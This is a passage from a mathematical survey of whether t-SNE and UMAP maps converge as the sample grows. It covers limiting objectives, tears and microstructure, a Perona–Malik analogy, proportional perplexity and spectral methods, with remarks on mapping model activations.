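Activations may also fit poorly with the theorem's assumptions of a single dimension d and a density that never drops to zero inside the region. Some groups of tokens might lie along a curve while others fill many dimensions. Along a curve, where d = 1, h² falls 10,000-fold over the same range of sample sizes. If the argument holds for each group separately, attraction would weaken at very different rates across the map, and the curve-like groups would stretch out relative to the others as the sample grew.

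### When there are no neighbourhoods to preserve

The rival map S works because it is spread out but still keeps neighbours close. For some data, no such map exists, and the best t-SNE map shrinks.

Zhang and Steinerberger (2021), in *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits*, worked out a case of this kind. To model a single, perfectly homogeneous cluster, they specified the affinities directly instead of computing them from vectors. They used a random k-regular graph, in which each of the n points has exactly k neighbours and the links are otherwise random. They set k to a fixed fraction p of n.

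In such a graph, the number of links between two large groups of points depends almost entirely on the sizes of the groups. Wherever a layout puts the dots, a point's neighbours are therefore scattered across the map in the same way as everyone else. The attraction is no longer a local average. If D is the distance between two random dots, the objective is approximately

E[log(1 + D²)] + log E[1/(1 + D²)]

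By Jensen's inequality, this sum is never negative, and it is zero when all the dots are at the same point. Spreading the dots out still reduces the repulsion, but it now increases the attraction by at least as much.

The map does not collapse completely, because the graph is random and the attraction can differ a little from its average. Zhang and Steinerberger write the difference as s standard deviations. For a small ring of radius r, after dropping constants, the objective becomes

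r⁴ + √(3/2) · c · r², where c = s / (n√p)

If s is negative, the minimum is at r² = √(3/8)·|c|, so the radius is proportional to n^(−1/2) p^(−1/4). They substitute p = k/n and state the result as k^(−1/4) n^(−1/4). This second form can mislead because k grows with n when p is fixed. Four times as many points should then halve the ring's radius. They also prove that, among circularly symmetric layouts, a thin ring is best if s is negative and a single point is best if s is positive.

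They tested 10,000 to 40,000 points, linking each point to between 5% and 10% of the others, and ran every combination ten times. Rings appeared and tended to shrink as n grew, but the exponent is much less certain. With 40,000 points and k = 4,000, the ring was still about 0.1 across, whereas they expect the formula to be accurate only below about 0.001. At the predicted rate, shrinking the ring to that size would take 10,000 times as many points. The sign of s is also unresolved. The theory gives a ring only when s is negative, but the measured values were scattered around zero.

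The shrinking ring does not contradict Murray and Pickarski's theorem, because the model does not meet two of the theorem's assumptions. The model has no space in which neighbours are close to one another, and its number of neighbours grows in proportion to n. It still gives reason for caution when interpreting shapes in a map, since the map shows a ring although nothing in the graph is circular.

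Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, show that actual vectors can produce the same collapse. If more than three points are all equally far from one another, every bandwidth gives the same uniform affinities, and the only optimal two-dimensional map puts all the points in one spot. They also show that for random points on a sphere whose dimension grows with the sample, the best map at a fixed bandwidth puts nearly all the points inside a tiny ball.

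Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly equidistant, so activations with no lower-dimensional structure would come close to Li and Mossel's case. But their result for the sphere holds the bandwidth fixed, whereas t-SNE in normal use would narrow it until even small differences in distance produced about 30 effective neighbours, so the result doesn't predict that an ordinary map of such activations would collapse. It shows that the expansion in Murray and Pickarski's theorem depends on the geometry of the data as well as on the formula for the objective.

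### Early exaggeration as compensation

Murray and Pickarski use their result to explain early exaggeration, the temporary boost to attraction at the start of a run. In their reading, attraction weakens as the sample grows, and the boost could offset this.

The explanation is plausible in direction, but the amounts don't match. The usual factor is 12 whatever the sample size, while the loss grows like 1/h². For two-dimensional data, going from 10,000 to a million points would require a factor 100 times larger. As Li and Mossel point out, a temporary factor also leaves the final objective unchanged and affects only which local minimum the run reaches and how quickly.

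Another explanation doesn't involve a weakening attraction. Cai and Ma (2022), in *Theoretical Foundations of T-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, showed that the early phase behaves like a spectral method, which arranges points by the leading eigenvectors of the neighbour graph, and so gives the run a good starting layout. They then describe an amplification phase, in which clusters repel one another and the map expands, and a final phase, in which the map stabilises. This explains why the early phase helps at a fixed sample size, where Murray and Pickarski's limit plays no part.

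If the problem is that the attraction fades as the sample grows, multiplying it by a constant for part of the run cannot solve it. Murray and Pickarski therefore propose a modified objective that multiplies the attraction by 1/h² for the whole run.

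## What happens when the map is rescaled

The best t-SNE maps spread without limit as the sample grows, but this may be harmless, because the scale of a map has no meaning. Calder and colleagues, including both of the people who proved the original non-convergence theorem, asked whether the shape settles once the map is rescaled to cancel the growth. They found that the answer depends on the dimension of the data. When one-dimensional data is mapped onto a line, there is a unique best smooth map in the limit. When the data has more dimensions than the map, the limiting objective has no best map, because cutting the data into finer pieces always improves the score.

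### The objective in new units

In the earlier example of the unit square, the best enlarged copy had a side of about 370 at a bandwidth of 0.01 and about 5,000 at 0.001. The map therefore grows slightly faster than 1/h. This suggests writing the positions on the page as T(x_i)/h, so that T keeps roughly the same size while the factor 1/h accounts for most of the growth. The two parts of the objective become

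A_n[T] = (1/n) Σ_ij p(j|i) log(1 + |T(x_i) − T(x_j)|² / h²)

R_n[T] = log [ 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_i≠j 1 / (1 + |T(x_i) − T(x_j)|² / h²) ]

Apart from a constant, this is still the t-SNE objective, so its best maps are the best t-SNE maps multiplied by h. But the attraction no longer fades as h shrinks. Neighbours in the data are about h apart, and a smooth T keeps them about h apart in the map, so the ratio inside the logarithm stays about the same.

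For two-dimensional maps, Calder and colleagues derive this limit, up to a constant:

E[T] = ∫ avg_w log |DT(x)w|² ρ(x) dx + log ∫ ρ_Y(y)² dy

The first term, the attraction, averages the logarithm of |DT(x)w|² over all directions w and all data points x. DT(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the map at x, so |DT(x)w| is the factor by which the map stretches a tiny step from x in the direction w. The term grows only logarithmically as the map pulls neighbours apart, and nearly everything below follows from this logarithmic growth.

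The second term is the repulsion. ρ_Y is the density of dots on the page, and the integral of its square is the average density around a dot. If the dots fill an area S evenly, the integral is 1/S and the repulsion is −log S, so spreading the dots out lowers this term.

Doubling the size of a map adds 2 log 2 to the attraction and subtracts 2 log 2 from the repulsion. The total doesn't change, so the objection about scale is correct, and the size of the map is irrelevant in the limit. The perplexity is also irrelevant, because a wider bandwidth at x multiplies the stretch by a factor that doesn't depend on the map, and the logarithm turns that factor into an added constant.

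Data that fill a unit square evenly show what the formula rewards. Suppose the map stretches the square into a rectangle with sides a and b. The attraction is then 2 log((a + b)/2), the repulsion is −log(ab), and the total is

log [ (a + b)² / 4ab ]

This score is zero if a = b and positive otherwise. A rectangle twice as long as it is wide scores 0.12, and one four times as long scores 0.45. By Jensen's inequality, no smooth map of the square can score below zero. So for these data, the faithful drawing achieves the lowest possible score at any size.

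The limit is a rough guide at realistic sample sizes, because the error bound for the repulsion shrinks only like 1/log(1/h). In a two-dimensional map, the number of dots at distance r grows with r while the repulsion between two dots falls like 1/r², so each doubling of the distance adds about the same amount of repulsion. Local density dominates only because there are many doublings between h and the width of the map. Halving the error bound requires squaring h, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001.

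### A limit for scores

The theorem behind this formula concerns a smooth map T that stays the same for every sample. As n grows and h shrinks slowly enough, the score of T approaches E[T], apart from constants that don't depend on the map.

t-SNE, however, looks for a new map each time. The theorem doesn't imply that the best map for n points approaches a best map for the limit, just as the convergence of the k-means objective did not guarantee that its solutions converge. The error bound also grows with the steepness of T and with how abruptly its slope changes. If the best maps develop sharper and sharper breaks as n grows, the bound says nothing about them.

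### From a line to a line

The problem is solvable when the data lie on a line and the map is also a line. (The attraction then takes a slightly different form, and the map grows exactly like 1/h.) If such a map doubles back on itself, unfolding it leaves every local stretch as it was, so the attraction stays the same. The dots no longer overlap, so the repulsion falls. The best smooth map therefore runs in one direction, and the objective depends only on its slope u:

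E = ∫ Φ(σ(x)u(x)) ρ(x) dx + log ∫ ρ(x)² / u(x) dx

Here σ(x) is the local bandwidth in units of h, and Φ(v) is the average of log(1 + v²z²) over neighbours, where z is each neighbour's distance in bandwidths.

At a minimum, small changes to the slope make no difference to first order. This gives an equation for each x,

Θ(σu) = b σρ, with Θ(v) = v²Φ′(v)

where b is a single number shared by all points. Θ is strictly increasing, so b determines the slope everywhere, and only one value of b is consistent with the slopes it produces. Calder and colleagues then show that the resulting map scores better than every other smooth one, apart from shifts and reflections. The proof needs the attraction to have more than half its actual strength. With less, stretching the map always pays and there is no minimum.

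In one dimension, the best smooth map spaces the points equally, even when the data are clustered. The bandwidth σ in t-SNE is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the density of the data, so σρ is the same everywhere and the equation makes the map's slope proportional to ρ. The map therefore stretches crowded regions just enough to even them out. If the data have two dense clusters joined by a thin scatter of points, the best smooth map shows one uniform row.

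Infinitely many other maps, which are not smooth, are equally good. For example, we can tear the map at some point and move everything to the right of the tear one unit further along. A smooth map can approximate the tear with a steep ramp. If the ramp covers a thousandth of the data, its slope is about 1,000 and it adds about log(1 + 1,000²)/1,000 = 0.014 to the attraction. If it covers a millionth, it adds 0.00003. If the attraction grew with the square of the slope, as it does in SNE, the method t-SNE replaced, these ramps would add 1,000 and 1,000,000.

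In the limit, then, any finite number of tears leaves the map's score unchanged, wherever they are and however wide the gaps. Calder and colleagues describe the torn maps as optimal "in a relaxed sense", meaning that their score is the limit of the scores of smooth maps that approach them. By the same reasoning, the pieces can change order or direction without affecting the score, provided they don't overlap. So even in the one case with a unique smooth solution, an optimal map can omit a real gap in density or include a false one.

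### Three starting layouts

Calder and colleagues compared the limit with actual runs on 2,500 points between −1 and 1. The points came from two bell-shaped clusters over a thin uniform background. The clusters coincided in one dataset, overlapped in another and were well apart in the third. The bandwidth parameter h was 0.002, which gave each point roughly 25 to 45 neighbours. Each run took 100,000 steps of gradient descent.

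| Starting layout | Fall in the loss during the run | Final map |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 30% | many tears; loss well above the other two |
| The data's own positions | 1–2% | correct order, with several false gaps |
| The limit's best smooth map | under 0.2% | very close to the limit |

In the random runs, the steepness between tears agreed moderately well with the limit but varied widely. The runs in the last row are the best evidence that the limit describes real t-SNE maps. They started at the predicted answer, hardly moved, and ended with a loss about 0.3% below that of the second row, so the prediction is probably close to the true minimum.

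The experiment is weaker evidence about convergence, because it used only one sample size. It also shows that the loss is little help in telling a map with false gaps from one without them, since the two losses differed by only 0.3%. Someone mapping activations has no known solution to start from.

Even in the best runs, the slope jumped above and below the predicted value instead of settling at each point, and it matched the prediction only on average over short stretches. Calder and colleagues call this fine irregularity microstructure. It is harmless in this example because it averages out and the positions are nearly right.

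Haridas and Murray found similar breaks in maps on a page. In their runs on a straight line, the line broke and twisted in different places depending on the starting layout. The random start reached a slightly lower total than a PCA start, −5.482 against −5.476, although the PCA start kept the line in better order. (They did not enlarge the faithful drawing to t-SNE's scale, so its much worse score doesn't show that breaking the line helps.)

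They also mapped a flat grid of 400 points, which can be drawn perfectly. In two of nine runs from random starts, the grid twisted and split into two well-separated pieces, and all nine maps had smaller splits.

To explain such results, Haridas and Murray used symmetry to look for critical points, which are layouts where the gradient is zero and gradient descent stops. For data on a circle, they start from a map in which rotating the data by a fifth of a circle rotates the map by three fifths. Exact gradient descent preserves this relation, so it can only end in a map that also has it. Other pairs of rotations lead to other maps. Haridas and Murray deduce that t-SNE has infinitely many distinct critical points for data with full rotational symmetry.

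The deduction assumes that the map does not keep spreading during the run, and that a run which gives each data point a single position also does so in the limit. Both assumptions are conjectures. A critical point also need not be a good map. On a circle of 1,000 points, exact descent ended in a symmetric map with a total of −3.93. A standard t-SNE program, whose approximations break the symmetry slightly, started from the same layout and reached a better total of about −4.3.

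### Cutting a cube into slices

When the data lie on a line, tears in the map neither raise nor lower the loss. When the data have more dimensions than the map, tears can lower it. Calder and colleagues prove this for a cube of any dimension above that of the map, and a three-dimensional cube is enough to show how it happens.

If data fill a unit cube evenly, the simplest map ignores the third coordinate and flattens the cube onto a unit square. Points that differ only in that coordinate land on the same spot. The density on the square is 1, and the repulsion is zero.

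If we cut the cube horizontally into k slices, flatten each one onto its own unit square, and lay the squares side by side, the dots cover an area of k at a density of 1/k. The integral of the squared density is then k · (1/k)² = 1/k, and the repulsion is −log k.

Inside a slice, the map is the same flattening as before, so the attraction there doesn't change. The only extra attraction comes from the cuts. To keep the map continuous, we leave a thin layer between neighbouring slices, where the map moves quickly from one square to the next. If each layer is 1/k² thick, the layers together hold about 1/k of the data and stretch it by a factor of about k². The attraction they add is roughly (4 log k)/k, which goes to zero as k grows.

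| Slices | Attraction | Repulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −2.30 | −2.21 |
| 100 | −0.45 | −4.61 | −5.05 |
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −6.91 | −7.50 |

The limit omits constants, so the attraction can be negative. The total falls without bound as k grows, so a map with enough slices will score lower than any given map, and no map is best.

Rescaling doesn't remove the problem of the growing row of squares, even though it resembles the earlier problem of unlimited spread. Because size is irrelevant in the limit, we can shrink the row until it covers the area of the original square again. Each slice is then a small tile with sides of 1/√k. The repulsion returns to about zero, and the attraction now falls like −log k instead. On a page of fixed size, the objective therefore improves as the tiles become smaller and more numerous. This microstructure is more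 serious than the jitter in the one-dimensional runs because it doesn't average out to a smooth map.

The cuts also make closeness within a tile more reliable. In the flattened cube, two dots can touch although their points are a full unit apart. With 100 slices, the third coordinates of points in the same tile differ by at most 0.01, so dots that are close together in a tile come from points that are close together in the cube. The borders between tiles, however, correspond to nothing in the data, and a reader who treated each tile as a category would wrongly divide a uniform cube into 100 categories.

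The construction needs an extra dimension to cut along, so it fails when the data and the map have the same dimension. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to two-dimensional maps of the surface of a sphere, which is also two-dimensional, although Calder and colleagues say that their result partly explains why t-SNE breaks up that surface. The breaks may come from the sphere's curvature, from free tears or from poor local minima.

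### Why actual maps have few cuts

Ordinary t-SNE maps do not look like thousands of tiles, partly because lowering the score by one more unit takes almost three times as many slices. Calder and colleagues also think gradient descent is unlikely to find such a complex arrangement. They say that in practice t-SNE tends to make a small number of cuts.

The other reason is that cuts are free only in the limit. At a fixed bandwidth h, about a fraction h of the points lie close enough to a given cut to have neighbours on the other side. In the rescaled units those neighbours are at least about one unit away on the map, so each such pair costs about log(1 + h⁻²). For k slices, Calder and colleagues prove that the attraction is at least a constant times

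k · h · log(1 + h⁻²)

This penalty grows in proportion to k, while the repulsion falls only logarithmically with k, so eventually another cut makes the score worse.

A heuristic calculation gives a rough estimate of that point. If we set all the unknown constants to 1, the value of k that minimises k · h · log(1 + h⁻²) − log k is k = 1/(h log(1 + h⁻²)).

| Bandwidth h | Cost per cut | Best number of cuts |
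|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | about 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | about 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.014 | about 72 |

Different constants could easily change these numbers severalfold, and the calculation considers only parallel cuts. The trend that a smaller bandwidth h makes more cuts worthwhile is more trustworthy. At a constant perplexity, h shrinks as the sample grows. For three-dimensional data with h = 0.1 at 10,000 points, h would fall to 0.022 at a million, and the best number of cuts would rise from about 2 to about 6.

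In higher dimensions the bandwidth shrinks more slowly, but there are more directions to cut along. Ten-dimensional data have eight spare directions, so cutting the data in two along each of them gives 2⁸ = 256 pieces, and cutting them in three gives 3⁸ = 6,561. A small error in the penalty for a cut therefore changes the number of pieces by a large factor, and the heuristic can't predict how many patches a map of activations should have. It does suggest that the number will depend on the sample size, so a count of patches in one map is poor evidence about the number of groups in the data.

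### A precedent in image processing

Mathematicians have met the same difficulty in the Perona–Malik equation, which Pietro Perona and Jitendra Malik proposed for removing noise from images without blurring the edges. It corresponds to lowering the energy

∫ log(1 + |∇u|²) dx

where u is the brightness of the image and ∇u is its slope. As in t-SNE, the penalty grows only logarithmically with the slope, so a sharp edge is cheap. For images this is the purpose of the method, since real objects have edges.

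*Convex integration and infinitely many weak solutions to the Perona-Malik equation* (Kim and Yan, 2015) proves that every smooth starting image, unless it is constant, leads to infinitely many weak solutions, which satisfy the equation in an averaged sense. Yet in practice a simple program for the equation works well and has been widely used for decades. This puzzle is known as the Perona–Malik paradox. Part of the explanation may be that a program works on a grid of pixels, which sets a smallest length. The bandwidth could play a similar role in t-SNE.

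Picenni (2023), in *Staircasing effect for minimizers of the one-dimensional discrete Perona-Malik functional*, analyzes a one-dimensional version on an interval divided into n cells, with an added penalty for departing from a given curve f. As n grows, the best solutions converge to f, but under magnification they are staircases of flat steps and sudden jumps. The length of a step is proportional to (log n / n)^(1/3), so the steps shrink much more slowly than the cells.

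With a slope of 1 and a penalty of weight 1, a step is about 0.048 long on a grid of a million cells, so it covers about 48,000 cells. With a billion cells, a step is about 0.0055 long and covers about 5.5 million. The steps are therefore much longer than the grid cells, and the staircase remains however fine the grid is. Gobbino and Picenni (2022), in *A quantitative variational analysis of the staircasing phenomenon*, find the same effect when a small penalty on curvature replaces the grid, so the grid is not the cause.

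By analogy, t-SNE maps might converge in their overall arrangement while the patches inside it become smaller and more numerous. A reader could then trust the coarse layout but not the patches. The comparison is weak, though, because Picenni's solutions converge only because the added penalty ties them to f. Nothing in t-SNE's objective ties the map to a particular layout, so the coarse arrangement may not settle either.

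### What is still unknown

Nobody has proved that the best t-SNE maps converge as the sample grows, even when they map a line to a line. In that case the limit has only one smooth minimiser, and the experiments look encouraging. A proof would have to deal with the torn maps, which score as well as the smooth one in the limit.

Calder and colleagues leave open whether a best map exists in general when the data and the map are both two-dimensional. The evenly filled square is easy because its faithful drawing is optimal, but uneven densities are harder. The exact rate at which two-dimensional maps grow is also unknown, though it should be slightly faster than 1/h.

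For activations, the important case is data with more dimensions than the map, where the limiting objective has no minimiser for the maps to converge to. The maps might still approach something else, such as a coarse layout with a regular pattern of cuts, or they might have no limit. Calder and colleagues ask what the maps converge to, "if they do converge at all", and suggest looking at the objective before h reaches zero, when each cut still adds to the objective. They expect that version to behave better and think it may have a minimiser, but they have not proved it.

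They also do not establish how this carries over to UMAP. UMAP's effective repulsion has something in common with the limit for t-SNE, but it weakens as the sample grows, so the balance between attraction and repulsion may change differently than in t-SNE.

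## Settings in which a limit does exist

The standard t-SNE objective has no limit because neighbourhoods shrink as the sample grows and the attraction between points grows only logarithmically with their distance in the map. Changing either property can restore a limit. Setting the perplexity proportional to the sample size keeps the neighbourhoods from shrinking, and some other objectives have a stronger attraction. Each change makes the map worse at something people use t-SNE for.

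### A perplexity proportional to the sample size

In *Equilibrium Distributions for t-Distributed Stochastic Neighbour Embedding*, Auffinger and Fletcher (2023) set the perplexity to αn, where n is the sample size and α is a fixed share between 0 and 1. With α = 0.01, each point has 100 effective neighbours in a sample of 10,000 and 10,000 in a sample of a million. They assume the vectors are drawn independently from a bounded region, with a density that varies smoothly.

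The bandwidth at each point then settles to a positive value, and every pair of points keeps some attraction, however far apart the two points are. Apart from a constant, the limiting objective is

I[μ] = E[p(x, x′) log(1 + |y − y′|²)] + log E[1 / (1 + |y − y′|²)]

Here μ is a joint distribution of vectors x and positions y, (x, y) and (x′, y′) are independent draws from it, and p(x, x′) is the affinity of x and x′ relative to that of the average pair. Auffinger and Fletcher proved that the minimum of the t-SNE objective converges to the minimum of the objective above, and that the joint distribution of vectors and positions converges along a subsequence to a minimiser.

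The attraction between distant pairs stops the map from spreading. In the earlier unit-square example, enlarging the drawing from 1,000 to 10,000 units a side lowered the repulsion by 4.27. At a fixed bandwidth, almost all neighbours are already far apart at 1,000 units a side, so the same enlargement raises the attraction by 2 log 10 = 4.61. This makes the larger map worse, but only by about 0.3.

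The 2023 proof has a gap at this step. It tries to show that the dots do not escape to infinity by bounding the probability that a vector and its dot are both far away. But the data are bounded, so that probability is small even if the dots do escape. In *Equilibrium Distribution for t-Distributed Stochastic Neighbor Embedding with Generalized Kernels*, Gu and Auffinger (2026) give an argument that works for two-dimensional maps. They shift each map to a suitable centre, which doesn't change the objective, and then use the attraction between all pairs. Their argument requires the similarity curve on the map to fall at least as fast as 1/distance^m in m dimensions. The t-SNE curve falls like 1/distance², which is just fast enough for two dimensions but too slow for three.

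### What a subsequence leaves open

Convergence along a subsequence means that the maps approach a fixed distribution over some infinite set of sample sizes. The maps at other sizes may not approach it. For example, if the best map had one layout for every even n and a different one for every odd n, the even sizes alone would satisfy the 2023 theorem.

Gu and Auffinger prove the stronger result that the limit of any convergent subsequence is a best solution, even if the maps are only nearly optimal. A map of a large enough sample is therefore close to some best solution, but perhaps not to the same one each time. Full convergence would follow if there were only one best solution, apart from shifts, rotations and reflections. Neither paper proves this uniqueness, and it can fail for symmetric data. For example, rotating a uniform three-dimensional ball leaves the data distribution unchanged,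 but a map that showed the ball from above can now show it from the side. Both maps have the same score, so two fresh samples can give different views.

The limit is also a joint distribution of vectors and map positions, not necessarily an embedding map T that gives each vector one position. It can assign several positions to the same vector x, each with some probability. In a finite sample, nearly identical vectors would then land in different parts of the map. The theorems guarantee that the points have a limiting distribution, but they don't rule out this separation.

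The theorems also require the data to have a density in the full space. Activations that lie on a curved sheet inside a 4,096-dimensional space have no such density, so the theorems don't strictly apply to them.

### A null distribution for t-SNE

Auffinger and Fletcher describe their limit as a null distribution for t-SNE, meaning the distribution of dots to expect when the data are pure noise. As an example of such noise, they mapped 100,000 vectors spread evenly through a 500-dimensional cube. A clump in a map of activations is poor evidence of a group if noise produces similar clumps.

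The theorem gives no formula for this distribution, only the minimisation problem it solves. The distribution depends on α and on the kind of noise, and it describes the best map, which gradient descent may not find. In practice, researchers have to map artificial noise and look at the result.

Gu and Auffinger's experiments show how much the result can depend on the method. They mapped 3,000 vectors of Gaussian noise in 50 dimensions at a perplexity of 150. The t-SNE curve gave a roughly round cloud with a denser centre, and a Gaussian curve gave an evenly filled disc. The curve exp(−r⁴), where r is the distance on the page, gave three pronounced lobes, although the noise contained no groups. This curve meets their condition for a limit, so having a limit is no protection against false clusters. (Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover this example.)

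### The cost for large samples

The default perplexity of 30 is 1% of the data only when n is 3,000. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* also derives a proportional rule, because stable bandwidths require one. It notes that with 10,000 or 100,000 points, a small α still gives a perplexity in the usual range of 5 to 50. For much larger samples, the same α gives a perplexity above that range.

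The table shows the effect of three choices for a million points. The width is the side length of a cube that contains the given share of an evenly filled unit cube. The last column assumes that the program uses eight bytes per neighbour and stores three times as many neighbours per point as the perplexity, which is common.

| Perplexity | Share of the data | Width, d = 2 | Width, d = 10 | Memory for affinities |
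|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003% | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.7 GB |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.50 | 24 GB |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 240 GB |

For two-dimensional data, the proportional rule makes neighbourhoods about 18 times wider, so the map loses most of its fine detail. For ten-dimensional data, neighbourhoods are already wide at a perplexity of 30, and the rule makes them less than twice as wide. The rule is bad for small groups in any dimension. If a group contains 1,000 of the million tokens, at a perplexity of 10,000 at least a quarter of each member's affinity must go to tokens outside the group. At a perplexity of 30, all of it can go to other members.

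Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend averaging the affinities for perplexities of 30 and n/100 as a compromise. For very large samples, they suggest mapping a subsample first and using the result as the starting layout for the rest, which avoids most of the computation.

The averaged affinities probably do not give a limit. The half that comes from 30 neighbours still fades as n grows, and the other half is too weak to hold the map together. In the unit square example, enlarging the map tenfold raises the attraction term from that other half by 2.3 and lowers the repulsion term by 4.3. The best maps should therefore keep spreading as n grows, although the wide neighbourhoods may still improve the maps' overall arrangement.

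### Multiplying the attraction by 1/h²

Murray and Pickarski keep the perplexity growing more slowly than n and multiply the attraction by 1/h², which cancels its decay. For a fixed smooth map, the modified objective converges to

E[T] = (κ^(2/d) / 2πe) ∫ Σ_i |∇T_i(x)|² ρ(x)^(1−2/d) dx + log E[1 / (1 + |T(x) − T(x′)|²)]

where κ is the constant in the perplexity κnh^d, and T_1 and T_2 are the two coordinates of the map. The attraction is now quadratic, so doubling the slope of the map quadruples it. Murray and Pickarski prove that this limit has a minimiser if the data fill one connected region and their density is neither zero nor infinite there. Its minimisers are smooth if the density is. They expect the best maps of finite samples to converge to a minimiser of the limit but leave the proof to others.

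Requiring the region to be connected excludes the data that interest most readers. If the data fill two separate regions, moving their images apart on the map adds no attraction and always lowers the repulsion, so there is no best distance between them.

The theorem guarantees that a minimiser exists for every κ, but the minimiser can also be useless. By Jensen's inequality, the repulsion is never below −2V, where V is the total variance of the dots. For data that fill a unit square evenly, with bandwidth b and multiplier M, the attraction in the limit is at least π²Mb²V. So if Mb² is above 2/π², or about 0.2, no map scores better than one with all the dots on one spot. With a bandwidth of 0.01, this happens for any multiplier above about 2,000, which includes 1/b², or 10,000. Murray and Pickarski's h equals the bandwidth only up to a factor that depends on κ, so the user can avoid the collapse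 by choosing a smaller κ.

### Smoothing and separation

In SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, the attraction is quadratic because the curve on the page is a Gaussian, whose negative logarithm is a squared distance. For the version with symmetric affinities, Calder and colleagues derive the limit

E[T] = ∫ |DT(x)|² ρ(x)^(1−2/d) dx + log ∫ ρ_Y(y)² dy

with constants left out. The repulsion is the same as in the limit of two-dimensional t-SNE maps, but this objective has a minimiser even if the data have more dimensions than the map.

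The difference is how much a cut adds to the objective. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the steeper the ramp, the less it adds with t-SNE's logarithm and the more it adds with a quadratic attraction. If the attraction grew in proportion to the slope, every ramp of the same height would add the same amount, so the map could contain cuts, but each one would increase the objective. Calder and colleagues note that their methods also give a minimiser for a simple objective of this kind.

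Heavily penalizing tears in the map prevents false gaps but also real ones. When the data and the map each lie on a line, we can solve the SNE limit by hand. At the minimum, the map's slope u and the data density ρ satisfy 2u/ρ = cρ²/u² for some constant c, so u is proportional to ρ and the dots are equally spaced, as they are in the best smooth t-SNE map. Two dense clusters therefore merge into one uniform row. But t-SNE can tear the row without increasing its loss in the limit, and a tear may fall where the data are sparse.

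Calder and colleagues connect this smoothing to SNE's poorer maps, in which clusters crowd together or overlap. Gu and Auffinger's maps of 3,000 MNIST images fit that explanation. The t-SNE curve separated the digits more than the Gaussian curve, which compressed them into a more continuous cloud. Even with the t-SNE curve, 4 and 9 stayed close together or partly mixed, as did 3, 5 and 8. These maps all used the same sample size, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not test convergence.

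### Spectral methods

Laplacian eigenmaps, a standard spectral method, drops the repulsion altogether. It builds a neighbour graph with weights w_ij and minimises

Σ_ij w_ij |y_i − y_j|²

while requiring each axis of the map to have variance 1 and the axes to be uncorrelated. These constraints keep the dots from collapsing. The solution consists of eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, so there are no poor local minima and the result doesn't depend on a starting layout.

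Spectral methods have the consistency theorems that t-SNE lacks. Belkin and Niyogi (2006) prove in *Convergence of Laplacian Eigenmaps* that, for points drawn uniformly from a smooth curved surface, the eigenvectors approach fixed functions on the surface if the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough. Von Luxburg, Belkin and Bousquet (2008) prove convergence at a fixed bandwidth in *Consistency of spectral clustering*. As with PCA, a single axis converges only if its eigenvalue is separate from the others.

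The limiting map can still represent the data poorly. If the data evenly fill a rectangle 3 units long and 1 unit wide, the two smoothest functions that satisfy the constraints are, apart from scale, cos(πx/3) and cos(2πx/3), where x is the position along the length. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, every point lands on a parabola, and the map doesn't show position across the width. This happens for any rectangle more than twice as long as it is wide, and a larger sample only makes the parabola sharper. When the data form well-separated clusters, the leading eigenvectors are nearly constant on each cluster, so the map shrinks each one almost to a point.

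Ordinary t-SNE also goes through a spectral stage. At the start of a run the dots lie in a tiny blob, so all the factors 1/(1 + distance²) are close to 1 and all the q_ij are nearly equal. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies the positions by nearly the same matrix. Repeated multiplication amplifies the matrix's leading eigenvectors, and early exaggeration strengthens the part of the matrix that comes from the data. Cai and Ma proved that this early phase is asymptotically equivalent to repeated multiplication by a matrix, known as power iteration. According to Murray and Pickarski's summary of the result, one can replace the whole phase with a spectral map and continue from there when the data are strongly clustered.

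This may explain why t-SNE maps of different samples often share a coarse arrangement, since they start from similar spectral layouts. It doesn't guarantee that the finished map has a limit, because the rest of the run minimises the ordinary objective and can break up the initial layout.

### Where UMAP stands

Calder and colleagues list the extension of their results to UMAP as an open problem. UMAP's mathematical derivation explains how to construct the neighbour graph from a given finite sample, but does not address what happens as n grows. *The Theory behind UMAP?* (Wegmann, 2026) lists several errors in the published derivation, including a scaling factor that can require division by zero and a map that can increase distances when the derivation requires that it never does. Wegmann repairs the second error by measuring distance as the sum of the coordinate differences. The repairs make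 the derivation sound but do not prove consistency.

A rough calculation suggests that UMAP has the same basic problem as t-SNE. The repulsion between any one pair of dots weakens like 1/n, but each dot has proportionally more dots pushing on it, so the total push stays about the same. Using the effective loss that Damrich and Hamprecht derived, and t-SNE's curve in place of UMAP's very similar one, the averaged objective is approximately

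E[log(1 + D²)] over neighbours + 5 E[log(1 + 1/D²)] over random pairs

where D is the distance on the page. For a fixed smooth map, the first term fades like h² and the second does not, so the best map should spread as n grows.

A UMAP map should spread more slowly than a t-SNE map as the sample grows, because UMAP's repulsion can't fall below zero. If we enlarge a map by a factor λ, the attraction grows like λ²h² and the repulsion shrinks roughly like (log λ)/λ². The two balance when λ is near 1/√h. Going from 10,000 to a million points would make a UMAP map of two-dimensional data about three times as wide, compared with at least ten times for t-SNE. The estimate ignores cuts, and real runs stop after a set number of steps, so it doesn't show whether the shape settles.

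In UMAP, setting n_neighbors to a fixed share of n should stop the spread, as setting perplexity to a fixed share of n does in t-SNE. The theorems of Auffinger, Fletcher and Gu don't cover UMAP, because they rely on t-SNE's division by the sum over all pairs, which UMAP leaves out.

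## What a two-dimensional picture cannot show about its data

A map with a large-sample limit can still misrepresent its data. Two dimensions cannot preserve all the neighbourhoods in most high-dimensional data, so any method, however well it optimises, must misplace some points. t-SNE also discards some information about distances before it places any points.

### A modest definition of success

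The usual defence of t-SNE and UMAP is that they only need to preserve neighbourhoods. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this aim into a definition and ask how many dimensions it takes. They start from a neighbour graph, which has a link between any two points that count as neighbours. A map α-preserves the graph if there is a distance r on the page such that

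- neighbours are always less than r apart, and
- points that are not neighbours are always at least αr apart.

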